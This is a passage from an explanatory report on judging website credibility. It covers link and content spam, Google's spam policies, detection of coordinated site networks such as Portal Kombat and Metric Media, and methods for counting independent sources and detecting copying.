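When someone hijacks a closed newspaper's address, hundreds of old articles on other sites may still link to it. Those links were meant for the newspaper, so a system should ignore any link older than the site's last change of operator. Search engines can do this from their own crawl histories, which record roughly when each link first appeared.

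Hackers can also add links to a site without its owner knowing. Small publishers with outdated software are probably most exposed. If B was hacked, penalizing it for linking to a farm would punish a victim. A warning and time to remove the links would be fairer than an immediate penalty.

### From word statistics to content farms

Ntoulas and colleagues analyzed the text of pages rather than the links between them. They labelled 17,168 English-language pages by hand and judged 2,364 of them, or 13.8%, to be spam. They then measured features such as average word length, the share of text inside links, and how much each page shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text shrinks most.

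The best single measure, compression, caught only 27.9% of the spam and misjudged 12% of all pages. A combination of ten decision trees, each trained to focus on the pages earlier trees had got wrong, caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 honest pages, about 1.3%. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1/64, or −6 in log-odds, which is very strong for evidence from the page alone.

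Most of these measures detect faults typical of cheap automatic text in 2004, such as endless repetition, run-together words and improbable phrases. An article from a current language model has none of these faults, so the same classifier would probably pass it. Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt, but suggested that detection could succeed without being perfect. They hoped it would eventually make effective spam more expensive than genuine content. Spam is now much cheaper than genuine content for a content farm that rewrites other people's reporting.

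People wrote cheap articles in bulk before language models could. Hyung-Jin Kim, the engineer in the exhibit, recalled that content farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands on each topic. He started Google's page quality team in response, around 2008. Word statistics don't help much against such articles because students write ordinary sentences.

Google's Panda update of 2011 lowered the ranking of sites with a lot of thin or low-quality content. The Penguin update of 2012 did the same to sites with manipulative links. Penalizing whole sites gave operators more to lose by publishing a poor article, but they could still escape the penalty by starting again under a new name. Penguin also created a risk that rivals would buy bad links to hurt an honest site. In 2016 Google changed Penguin so that it mostly discounted such links instead of demoting the site. Discounting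 is safer for honest publishers, but an operator whose bought link fails loses only the price of the link.

### Google's rules since 2024

In March 2024 Google announced policies on expired domains, scaled content abuse and site reputation abuse. Scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little or no value to users. The policy applies however the pages were made, so Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote them. One of the listed examples is creating several sites to hide the scale of the operation, which seems to describe many of the French farms.

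Site reputation abuse means publishing a third party's material on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. Google gives the example of a medical site that hosts a page about the best casinos. The practice works because Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. This presumption is a reasonable way to handle cold start for individual pages, but it also makes space on a respected site worth buying. The third party gets all the trust of the host's domain, whereas a link would pass on only a share of it.

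When Google suspects that a section of a site is abusing the site's reputation, human reviewers look at whether the section resembles the rest of the site, whether its quality is similar, who takes responsibility for it and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google says it would probably leave alone a coupon section that a newspaper edits jointly with a partner and openly takes responsibility for. It would probably act against an unsigned article promoting CBD oil on a business site if the text duplicated a marketplace's own copy. Google also says in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that moving such material to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to cause a problem, because the material can no longer exploit the original site's reputation.

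#### The European dispute

Some news publishers earn money from material supplied by commercial partners. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was treating these publishers unfairly, because its monitoring indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried such material (SCL, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, 2025). The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Google offered changes in May 2026 (The Next Web, *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking*, 2026).

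Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), a penalty since 30 August 2026 affects only users outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For users inside it, Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits.

ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from an American think tank critical of the Digital Markets Act, argues that the change could make search results in Europe more susceptible to spam. The European Commission welcomed the change and plans to monitor how Google carries it out.

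For a reputation system, ranking the section separately looks like the better design. The casino pages lose the hospital's reputation and start with whatever trust a new site gets, and nobody has to prove what the hospital intended. The publisher can still sell the space, but at a lower price, because buyers no longer get the hospital's reputation. ITIF's concern would still be justified if Google rarely separated such sections. Google says only that it "may" do so, and has not published how often it does.

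#### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

According to Google's public list of ranking updates, the August 2025 spam update took nearly 27 days to complete. The spam updates of March, June and August 2026 each took between 20 hours and three days, so Google can now deploy a change much faster, although speed doesn't show how many farms were affected.

The March update did not target link spam or site reputation abuse, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). The latest update on the list that Google named for link spam began in December 2022. Google also acts between updates, through automated systems and human reviewers, so it may have penalized bought links since then. But outsiders cannot measure how much a bought link still helps a site rank. Google's policies now also count attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search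 results as spam.

### Learning from links and text together

TrustRank uses a fixed rule. A newer approach trains a model on the links and on examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy sites, so that it learns which patterns matter. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025), presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, is the largest test so far. It builds monthly maps of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each map covers more than 40 million domains and about a billion links, and the experiments used the three from October to December 2024.

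In one task, the models predicted Lin and colleagues' merged expert ratings, which run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error for December.

| Evidence | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (guess the average rating for every site) | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini, given only the domain name | 0.162 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text, one month | 0.111 |
| Links and text, three months | 0.107 |

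An error of 0.107 is about a third of the gap between the New York Times and Fox News. Using links alone reduces error by 23% compared with guessing, so links carry information about credibility. Adding links to a model that already has the text helps only a little. The links-only model's largest error was 0.76, compared with 0.51 for the text model.

Sites several links away contributed too. When the links-only model sampled 30 neighbours at each step, its error fell from 0.138 with one step to 0.129 with three. This gives some support to TrustRank's idea that the sites linking to a site's linkers also matter.

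#### What the 85% accuracy measures

The other task was to sort domains into reliable and unreliable. The best model was right 85% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. But about 98% of the 662,575 labelled domains came from collections of phishing sites, which imitate banks and shops to steal passwords, and legitimate sites for comparison. The 85% therefore mostly measures how well the model recognises phishing.

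Kondrup and colleagues also trained a model on the misinformation labels alone. When tested on the full mixture of domains, it was right only 47.1% of the time, worse than always giving the more common answer. This shows that what the model learned from misinformation sites doesn't transfer to phishing sites. The experiment didn't measure how well the model would recognise other misinformation sites, which is the figure needed for a news system.

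#### Links change quickly

The researchers trained a model on only the links in November's map. It was right 74.3% of the time in November but only 54.0% in December. The accuracy of a model that also used text fell only from 81.5% to 79.2%. The researchers think the links-only model did worse in December because just 19% of all the links in the three monthly maps appeared in every one.

TrustRank should be less vulnerable to this because it doesn't learn from last month's links, and a system can recalculate its scores from the same seeds on each new map. The scores would still change as links came and went, so averaging them over several months would make sense, as the best CrediBench model did with its own data. Averaging would delay the benefit a new site gets from its first good link, but a system could avoid that by averaging only over the months since the site appeared.

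#### The newest sites are missing

Kondrup and colleagues removed every domain with fewer than three links to keep the maps manageable. They argued that such domains are less likely to be relevant to a search. The TrustRank researchers had made a similar argument about unlinked sites two decades earlier. The three-link minimum would exclude a local newsroom in its second month whose only link came from the town library.

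The expert ratings have the same gap. The errors in the table therefore apply to sites already in the link graph, and they could be much larger for a site that is five weeks old. A fairer test would follow domains from their first appearance and record how well the model rated them at one month, three months and a year.

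## Finding websites run by the same operator

A new site has few links pointing to it and usually no rating, but a system can compare it with other new sites from its first day. If the system finds that one operator secretly runs thirty of them, it can treat evidence against one as evidence against all. This is hard because honest publishers also run groups of similar sites, and dishonest ones can make their sites look different.

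### Coordinated inauthentic behavior

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, while acting against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had used the platform to influence the 2016 American presidential election. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 papers on the subject and traces how Facebook's definition changed. The first version covered groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In October 2019 Facebook began requiring that fake accounts be central to the operation, and also counted misleading Facebook itself.

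Neither version specifies how closely the accounts must work together, and both depend on someone's judgement of what is misleading. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets they did not plan to use for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and weren't trying to mislead Facebook's users. Platforms also disagree about the same campaign. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a propaganda effort against Hong Kong's democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit found its posts poor and one-sided but not against the rules.

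The 2018 definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior fits the midterm network of 37 sites, which misled readers about who was behind them. The 2019 version is harder to apply because websites have no accounts. The nearest equivalent to a fake account is probably a newsroom that doesn't exist. The term also combines coordination with deception, which a reputation system should assess separately. Patch, for example, runs thousands of local sites under its own name, so they are coordinated but not inauthentic. Software can detect coordination by comparing sites, but somebody still has to find out whether the operator hides it.

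### Linking accounts that share rare traces

Most detection methods follow the approach in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). They rest on the assumption that unrelated users behave somewhat independently, so a surprising similarity between accounts is evidence of coordination. The similarity can be in any trace an account leaves, such as an image, a link or the time of a post.

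1. Choose the traces and record which accounts show each one. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Give each trace a weight, with rare traces counting for more.
3. Link every pair of accounts that share traces, and make the link stronger the more weight they share.
4. Discard the weak links and group the accounts that remain connected.

In 2020, Giglietto and others published a well-known special case that looks for Facebook pages posting the same links within a short time of each other.

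A common way to weight a trace is to divide the total number of accounts by the number that show it, then take the logarithm. The same formula works for websites. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 new news sites. The analytics identifier is a code in a site's pages that sends visitor counts to the owner's account with a measuring service.

| Trace | Sites showing it | Weight (base 2) |
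|---|---|---|
| Same large hosting company | 250 | 2 |
| Same popular page template | 125 | 3 |
| Same analytics identifier | 4 | 8 |

Two sites that share a host and a template have a link of strength 5, and two that share only an identifier have a link of strength 8. If the system discards links weaker than 6, only the second pair stays connected. As with log-odds, adding the weights is correct only if the traces are independent. A shared host and template aren't independent if the hosting company gives every customer that template.

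Weighting by rarity can also backfire on a large network. If one operator ran 250 of the 1,000 sites and used the same analytics identifier on all of them, that identifier would get no more weight than a popular host. A better baseline is how often unrelated sites would share a trace, which statisticians call a null model. Pacheco and colleagues planned to build such models, and Mannocci and colleagues report that the field still lacks well-defined ones.

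The cut-off for weak links is a choice. In their studies of images, retweets and posting times on Twitter, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links to limit false alarms. They used the simplest grouping rule, which adds an account to a group if it has a link to any member. This rule can find a large network from a few connections, but applied to websites, it can put a newspaper in the same group as a content farm because of a single wrong link.

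Their results also show that the links between accounts can't distinguish activists from propagandists. During the Hong Kong protests, the method found three groups with 315 accounts in all. One posted images in favour of the protests and the other two posted images against them. Coordinated accounts aren't necessarily automated either. In two of the three studies where the researchers could estimate automation, most of the flagged accounts looked human.

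### Traces that websites leave

Websites leave traces that social media accounts don't, because each site needs a domain name, a server and page code. The table shows what it costs an operator to remove the resemblance between its sites.

| Shared trace | Innocent reason for sharing it | Cost of making sites differ |
|---|---|---|
| Time of registration or first certificate | A web designer sets up many clients' sites at once | Earlier planning |
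| Server address | Cheap hosting puts many unrelated sites on one server | More hosting accounts to pay for and manage |
| Name servers | Large registrars give most customers the same ones | More providers to deal with |
| Analytics identifier | Someone copied a template with the code still in it | A separate account for every site, and more work to read the figures |
| Template and icon | A popular design | Very little, now that AI can write page code |
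| Posting rhythm | Many sites publish on the hour | Almost nothing |
| Text | News agencies and press releases | Almost nothing with a language model |

The traces that last longest are those that save the operator work every day. A shared analytics account, for example, lets one person see which of 200 sites are earning money. Using separate accounts to hide the connection would take the operator extra time for as long as the sites run.

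Analytics identifiers are visible in a page's code, so a hostile site could copy a newspaper's identifier and make the newspaper look like part of a farm. Evidence that requires control of both sites is safer. A certificate that lists two domains usually qualifies, because the issuer checks that the applicant controls each of them. However, some hosting services have put unrelated customers on the same certificate.

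### The eight-minute calculation

In the midterm network, 36 of the 37 sites were registered within the same eight minutes on 15 September. A day has 180 eight-minute periods, so if 36 unrelated founders had each picked a random moment that day, the chance that all 36 would fall in the same period would be (1/180)³⁵, or about 1 in 10⁷⁹. Letting the eight minutes start at any moment makes this about 36 times likelier, which is still negligible.

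That calculation is slightly misleading because someone did it only after noticing the cluster. Among enough sites, some coincidence will always turn up. A system that scans all registrations needs an estimate of how large a cluster chance alone would produce.

Suppose 1,000 news sites of all kinds launch each month, at least twice the number of farms NewsGuard was finding. That is about 33 a day, or 0.19 in an average eight-minute period. If the founders act independently, the standard formula for random arrivals (the Poisson distribution) gives the following numbers of clusters that would occur by chance.

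| News sites registered in one eight-minute period | How often chance produces this |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | about 1,000 times a year |
| 3 or more | about 60 times a year |
| 4 or more | about 3 times a year |
| 5 or more | about once in 10 years |

A system could therefore investigate every cluster of five or more and spend very little time on coincidences. If ten times as many sites launched, the threshold would have to rise to about a dozen, still far below 36. Real registrations bunch up during working hours, so the threshold should be a little higher at busy times.

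The system has to pick out the news sites before it compares registration times. When researchers tested PREDATOR, people were registering about 80,000 domains a day, or about 440 every eight minutes, and nearly all of those were unrelated. Close registration times are therefore useful evidence only when the sites also resemble each other in another way, such as having names that sound like local newspapers. Every site in the midterm network also had an unusual file that lists articles for language models. Checking for that file would probably have caught the 37th site, which timing alone would have missed.

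The arithmetic rules out independent founders. A web designer could still have registered the domain names for 36 separate clients that morning, but this is implausible because so many of the sites promoted candidates.

An operator can easily avoid this signal by spreading out its registrations, as anyone who read NPR's report now knows. If this operator had registered one site a day from 10 August, it would still have finished on 15 September and paid the same fees, and each registration would have been hard to pick out among about 33 others that day.

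Registration in a burst can therefore be strong evidence against a site, but registration outside one is little evidence in its favor. In the earlier illustration, 2% of honest sites and 16% of farms were part of a burst. A site in a burst loses 3 points of log-odds, while a site outside one gains only 0.2, because most farms don't register in bursts either. If operators learn to avoid bursts and the farms' share drops to 4%, the penalty shrinks to 1 point and the bonus to 0.03. A system should keep looking for bursts, since careless operators still exist, but shouldn't reward sites for registering outside them.

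### How VIGINUM found Portal Kombat

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, began by investigating one French-language site named Pravda, which led it to 193 sites that spread pro-Russian material. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Sites | Created | Evidence that connected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pravda" sites for Western countries | 5 | 2023 | One server address, identical page structure and design, the same outside links |
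| City news sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine | 41 | April to December 2022 | The letters "ZOV" in their code, and the same icon as the Pravda sites |
| Older Russian and Ukrainian local portals | 147 | 2013 to 2023 | Related server addresses, a common design, similar sections and links |

VIGINUM also tested the connection between the first two groups directly. The city sites used three server addresses in one block, so VIGINUM tried all 255 addresses in that block to see which one hosted the French Pravda site. It found the site at an address that the other four Pravda sites also used, a result it could not have got from public records alone.

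The shared block of addresses is only moderate evidence by itself, because it belonged to Reg.ru, a Russian company that sells domains and hosting to many customers. The identical icon and design make the case strong, and VIGINUM had high confidence that these two groups ran on the same infrastructure. VIGINUM was more cautious about the older portals, writing that their shared features "suggest" a common administrator. Many of the older portals' articles covered sport and local festivals.

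Registration dates helped, but a rule based on them would have missed some sites. Four of the five Pravda sites were registered on 24 June 2023, while the German one was registered in February and only became active in June. Exact times can also be useful, since four of the older portals were registered within 122 seconds on 1 April 2013. But at least 15 others are listed as registered at exactly midnight on 11 May 2013, probably because the records held no time. A program that treated midnight as the real time would also find false bursts of registrations among unrelated sites.

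The network made little effort to vary its text. The five Pravda sites published 152,464 items in under three months, all copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. Some of the French text showed signs of machine translation from Russian. The sites averaged only about 31,000 visitors each in November 2023, but the French site reached the top of Google's results for at least one narrow query, and a Wikipedia editor cited two of its articles.

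In a second report in February 2024, VIGINUM publicly identified TigerWeb, a company based in Crimea, as the operator of the sites. The network kept publishing after it was exposed, and its output has passed 3.7 million items, according to an analysis by the software company CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab that Aksyonova cites in the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media. BISI's *Russia’s Pravda Network* describes newer addresses in which a country's name comes before a shared domain. These addresses need no new registration, so there are no registration times to compare, but the shared domain makes it obvious that they belong together. The operator still publishes under a name that investigators already know, so it has evidently decided that concealment isn't worth much effort.

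### How the Tow Center found Metric Media

The American network was harder to trace because its sites belonged to several companies. In October 2019 the Lansing State Journal reported on about three dozen supposed local news sites in Michigan, owned by a company called Metric Media. Other newspapers raised the count to around 200, and by December the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had found at least 450. *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019) explains how the center found them.

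The 450 sites formed 21 networks under five organisations, and no single trace connected all of them. The sites used about 25 server addresses and more than 20 Google Analytics identifiers, only five of which appeared in more than one network. The largest network, with almost 130 sites, shared no server with any other, but its owner, Franklin Archer, shared analytics identifiers with two of the other organisations. Most of Metric Media's sites lacked the code of a performance-monitoring service that the other networks shared, but its Maryland sites had it and were on the same server as a group of Illinois sites owned by another organisation.

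The evidence connecting the companies therefore depended partly on a handful of sites. The same happens when software groups accounts by chains of links. The Tow Center's researchers could also check the connection in other ways. They found the same bylines on sites in different networks, and privacy policies that named one company, Locality Labs. The businessman Brian Timpone had some tie to all five organisations.

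It is highly unusual for unconnected sites to share analytics identifiers, as CJR says. CJR says the same of server addresses, but that is too strong, since small publishers on cheap hosting often share an address with unrelated sites. The address evidence is persuasive here because it agreed with all the other evidence.

The sites' output also looked similar. In two weeks Metric Media's 189 sites published more than 15,000 different stories, and only about a hundred carried a human reporter's name. Most of the rest came from press releases or from automated services that turned public data into text on subjects such as petrol prices. By August 2020 the whole network had more than 1,200 sites.

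### Hidden ownership and honest resemblance

Most similarity tests would flag an honest newspaper chain. Its papers share servers, templates, analytics accounts and often articles, and may all move to a new system on the same day. Grouping them under one operator would be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat having a common operator as a fault. Franchises are harder to judge, because each local site may have its own owner and editor while the parent company supplies everything the software can measure. Grouping those sites would make one dishonest franchisee's record count against the rest.

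Activists also coordinate. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 midterms had 404 Twitter accounts, all posting identical sequences of hashtags. They were using an app that sent President Trump a message on the user's behalf after each gun death. Some of the app's claims were inconsistent with records of gun violence, but joining a campaign is not in itself deceptive.

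Nobody knows how often detectors flag groups like these. Mannocci and colleagues found that research has concentrated on harmful, hidden and organised campaigns and completely neglected harmless, authentic and spontaneous coordination. False-alarm rates from this literature mostly measure how often detectors flag unconnected accounts, so they are probably too low for chains and campaigns.

Ownership tests avoid some of these errors by checking who controls and pays for a site, and whether it tells readers. The evidence comes from company registers, political spending reports, tax filings and the sites themselves. For Metric Media, CJR later used financial disclosures to trace $14 million from non-profits and political committees in 2021 and 2022. Another CJR investigation used public records to show that one donor held a management position in a company in the network. The sites disclosed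 neither the funding nor their work with special-interest groups.

This evidence is much better than a shared template at showing that an operator deceived readers, but it arrives late. The Tow Center had mapped 450 sites by December 2019, but its report on funding from undisclosed donors and collaboration with advocacy groups before the 2020 election came out in October 2021. Ownership can also stay hidden. Nobody has publicly identified the operator of the midterm network, so a system that acted only on proof of ownership would still cite the Kalamazoo Beacon.

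A practical approach is to group sites by similarity and then look for disclosure.

- If every site in the group plainly names the same owner, the system should treat them as one publisher, without a penalty.
- If the sites present themselves as separate and the evidence of a common operator is strong, all of them should lose trust.
- If the evidence is weak, a person should look at the sites or ask the publishers before any score changes.

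The disclosure has to be somewhere readers will see it. The Tow Center found that one site, the Mexico Business Daily, mentioned no affiliation on its contact or About pages. Its privacy policy named Locality Labs, but the homepage didn't link to the policy.

Some operators have good reasons to hide their identities. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of Arab Spring protesters, who hid theirs from governments that might punish them. An exiled newsroom with several sites could be in the same position. The system could treat its sites as one source without publishing or even knowing the owner's name. This would protect the newsroom and still keep it from being counted as several independent outlets.

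### When AI varies the text and the timing

The older detectors work because operators used to copy text rather than do the extra work of varying it. Language models have removed that work. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect on Telegram, using 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran.

Nobody knows which real channels are coordinated, so the researchers added fake campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the real data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing an invented story. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

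| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one another: 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post: 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words | Reworded stories with distinctive invented names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours without such names: 0.74–0.80 |
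| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel: 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

A detector for shared links worked perfectly only when the campaign included a link. Comparing meaning worked best, and it caught campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

The scores of 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet campaigns make the detector look more useful than it is. Campaign channels ranked above most real channels, but below the real channels that most resembled one another. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. Catching 80% of the quietest campaign's channels required a threshold that also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. With ten campaign channels and 195 real ones, the detector would flag 8 campaign channels and about 32 real ones.

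The wrong flags were also unevenly distributed. The detector flagged 30% of the channels that the researchers classed as alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, with only eight Israeli channels. The pattern still makes sense, because the channels most at risk were those that relay the same sources as their neighbours. Similarly, a poorly designed website detector could mistake small newspapers that rely on agency copy for a farm network.

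Antonakaki and Ioannidis then placed similar campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Every detector failed, and even the comparison of meaning scored only about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. The simulation exaggerates the problem because one model wrote everything. But as more honest newsrooms draft with the same few models, similar articles will become weaker evidence that sites share an operator.

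The results transfer only partly to websites. Unlike Telegram channels, websites have domain registrations, servers and sometimes analytics codes, and these traces remain when a model rewrites an article. Real operators may also be lazier than the simulated ones, as Portal Kombat was, or more patient. The fake channels had two weeks of history, but a real operation might build up its sites for months. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis had earlier proposed combining several collective signs of a synthetic campaign, such as similar meaning, repeated rhetoric and synchronised spread. Their Telegram results suggest that an operator can suppress most of these signs at once by publishing less.

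A commercial farm earns less when it publishes less, so it can't easily avoid detection by reducing its volume. A political operator with a few dozen sites and one message can publish little. The most useful evidence against that kind of operator is likely to be a mistake in setting up the sites. The system should therefore save the registration, server and certificate records of every new news site it sees, because some of these records change or disappear before anyone checks them.

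## Counting how many independent sources support a claim

Knowing which sites share an operator also helps in judging how much their agreement supports a claim. A story carried by several outlets is more believable only if they reached it separately, so a chatbot that finds one claim on five pages may have less support for it than it appears to. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives two examples of false stories that spread across many sources: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines.

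### What agreement is worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right about such claims 70% of the time. Each independent source that supports the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Five such sources multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵, about 69, which raises the probability to 98.6%. If four of the five copied the other one, they would have published the same thing whether it was true or false. The copies therefore don't change the odds, and the probability is 70%, the same as with one source.

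Most groups of sites fall between these extremes. The effective number of sources in a group is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler.

| Correlation between errors | 5 sites count as | 37 sites count as | Most that any number can count as |
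|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 37 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

If all 37 sites in the midterm network made the same claim, and their errors had a correlation of 0.95, they would count as about 1.05 sources. They would raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 71%, barely more than one site would. A system that treated them as independent would put the odds at about 40 trillion to one in its favor.

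The formula is exact only when errors follow a normal distribution and every pair is equally correlated. For yes-or-no claims, its count is slightly too high. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth 1.27 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.36. This error matters much less than the difficulty of estimating ρ, which requires a record of errors that new sites don't have. A system therefore has to choose ρ by judgement, with a value close to 1 for sites with a common operator and a lower one for separate newsrooms.

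The value for separate newsrooms shouldn't be 0 either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI agents sharing a model family or a collection of documents may be much less independent than they look. Newsrooms that use the same chatbot for background research could make the same mistake without reading each other's work.

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) tested a system that combined estimates from language-model agents as if they were independent, even when the agents had read the same document. With one report from one document, the true value fell within the system's stated range 94% of the time. With 32 reports from that document, this dropped to 26% because the system had become far too confident. The problem disappeared once the reports drew on 16 separate documents.

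Bara also proved that no method using only the reports can always distinguish copying from independent agreement, since both can produce identical text. A system therefore needs other evidence, such as registration records, or enough reports for patterns of copying to show.

### Inferring copying from shared errors

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, looked for signs of copying in the mistakes that sources share. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so careful sources will often independently give the same right answer but rarely the same wrong one.

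The standard settings are a 20% error rate for each source, 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier that copies 80% of its answers. Each fact that two sources both cover then changes the odds that one copied the other.

| What the two sources publish | Odds of copying multiply by |
|---|---|
| The same true answer | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | about 400 |
| Different answers | 1/5 |

If a pair of sources starts with a 20% chance of being linked by copying, one shared false answer raises it to 99%, while one shared true answer raises it only to 23%. Ten shared true answers with no disagreement would raise it to 61%, which is unfairly high for two good newspapers. If both sources are known to be right 98% of the time, the same ten answers leave the chance at about 23%. Knowing how accurate each source is therefore helps detect copying, but measuring that accuracy requires knowing which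 answers are true.

The researchers solve this by estimating all three in a loop.

1. Assume that every source is equally accurate.
2. Estimate the chance of copying between each pair of sources from the answers they share.
3. Add up the votes for each answer, giving accurate sources more weight and probable copiers less.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its answers are true.
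5. Return to step 2, and stop when the accuracies settle.

In step 3, a source that probably copied keeps part of its vote because it may have found some answers itself. If three equally accurate sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, the first gets a full vote, the second gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote, and the third gets 0.68² ≈ 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes.

In the researchers' example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source A is entirely correct, and D and E copied from C with some changes.

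| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| C | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| D | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| E | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong because each of C's errors gets three votes. After one round of the loop, C, D and E still look about as accurate as A. But they share several answers now rated false, so the program gives their votes less weight, A's answers gain support and A's estimated accuracy rises. By the fourth round, the program gets all five employers right. Its final accuracy estimates are 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, close to the true shares of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

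The program has to look for copying from the first round. Otherwise a widely copied source gets the most votes early on, and the program treats its errors as truths that the copiers happen to share. In simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple majority vote.

The researchers also tested the method on book listings from 877 online bookstores, using the covers of 100 books to check the listed authors. A majority vote got 71 right. Accounting only for the stores' accuracy gave 79, accounting only for copying between stores gave 83, and accounting for both gave 87. Allowing for similar spellings as well brought the total to 89.

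Determined adversaries can still defeat this method. In one simulation, 25 honest sources faced a group of falsifiers who all gave the same false answer. Even 1,000 falsifiers could not overturn one true answer if they copied everything from one another. But four falsifiers could do it if their leader was accurate about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its answers, filling in the rest at random. Overturning five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers.

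This makes political networks hard to detect, since they may need only one false claim to succeed. The Kalamazoo Beacon would be even harder to catch because its network mostly published true facts and it had only 16 stories to compare with those on other sites. The method suits catalogues and databases, where sources cover hundreds of the same facts.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues later worked on a similar idea at Google. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) scores sites by the correctness of the facts on their pages instead of by their links. A site's score is the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct, so covering few facts doesn't lower its score.

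Sixteen programs extracted facts as triples, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs made far more mistakes than the websites did. If a program misread a correct page, a simple method would count the error against the site. The researchers therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs and the sites separately, using a loop like the one above. They used Freebase, a large database of facts, to set the starting values.

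The dataset contained 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages on 26 million websites. The system could score only 5.6 million of those sites, about a fifth, because it needed at least five reliably extracted triples from each. Just over half of the scored sites got more than 0.8.

The researchers checked 100 sites with Knowledge-Based Trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method could find accurate sites that few others linked to. It also gave low scores to some popular sites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. These results are encouraging for small honest publishers, since a new site could earn a good score before anyone links to it.

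The weakness of this method is that it needs known answers to check claims against, and Freebase could settle only 26% of the triples. For the rest, the system relied on agreement among sites. It treated the sites as independent because the researchers could not yet run copy detection on billions of sources. A false claim on fifty copied pages would therefore look well supported, and every site carrying it would gain credit. Original reporting would be at a disadvantage, as it is in article grading.

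Accurate filler can also raise this score. Of the 100 high-scoring sites, 12 stated too few non-trivial facts. The researchers' example of a trivial fact is that a Hindi film is in Hindi.

### Counting groups instead of pages

For news, it is usually more practical to trace where a claim came from than to infer copying from errors.

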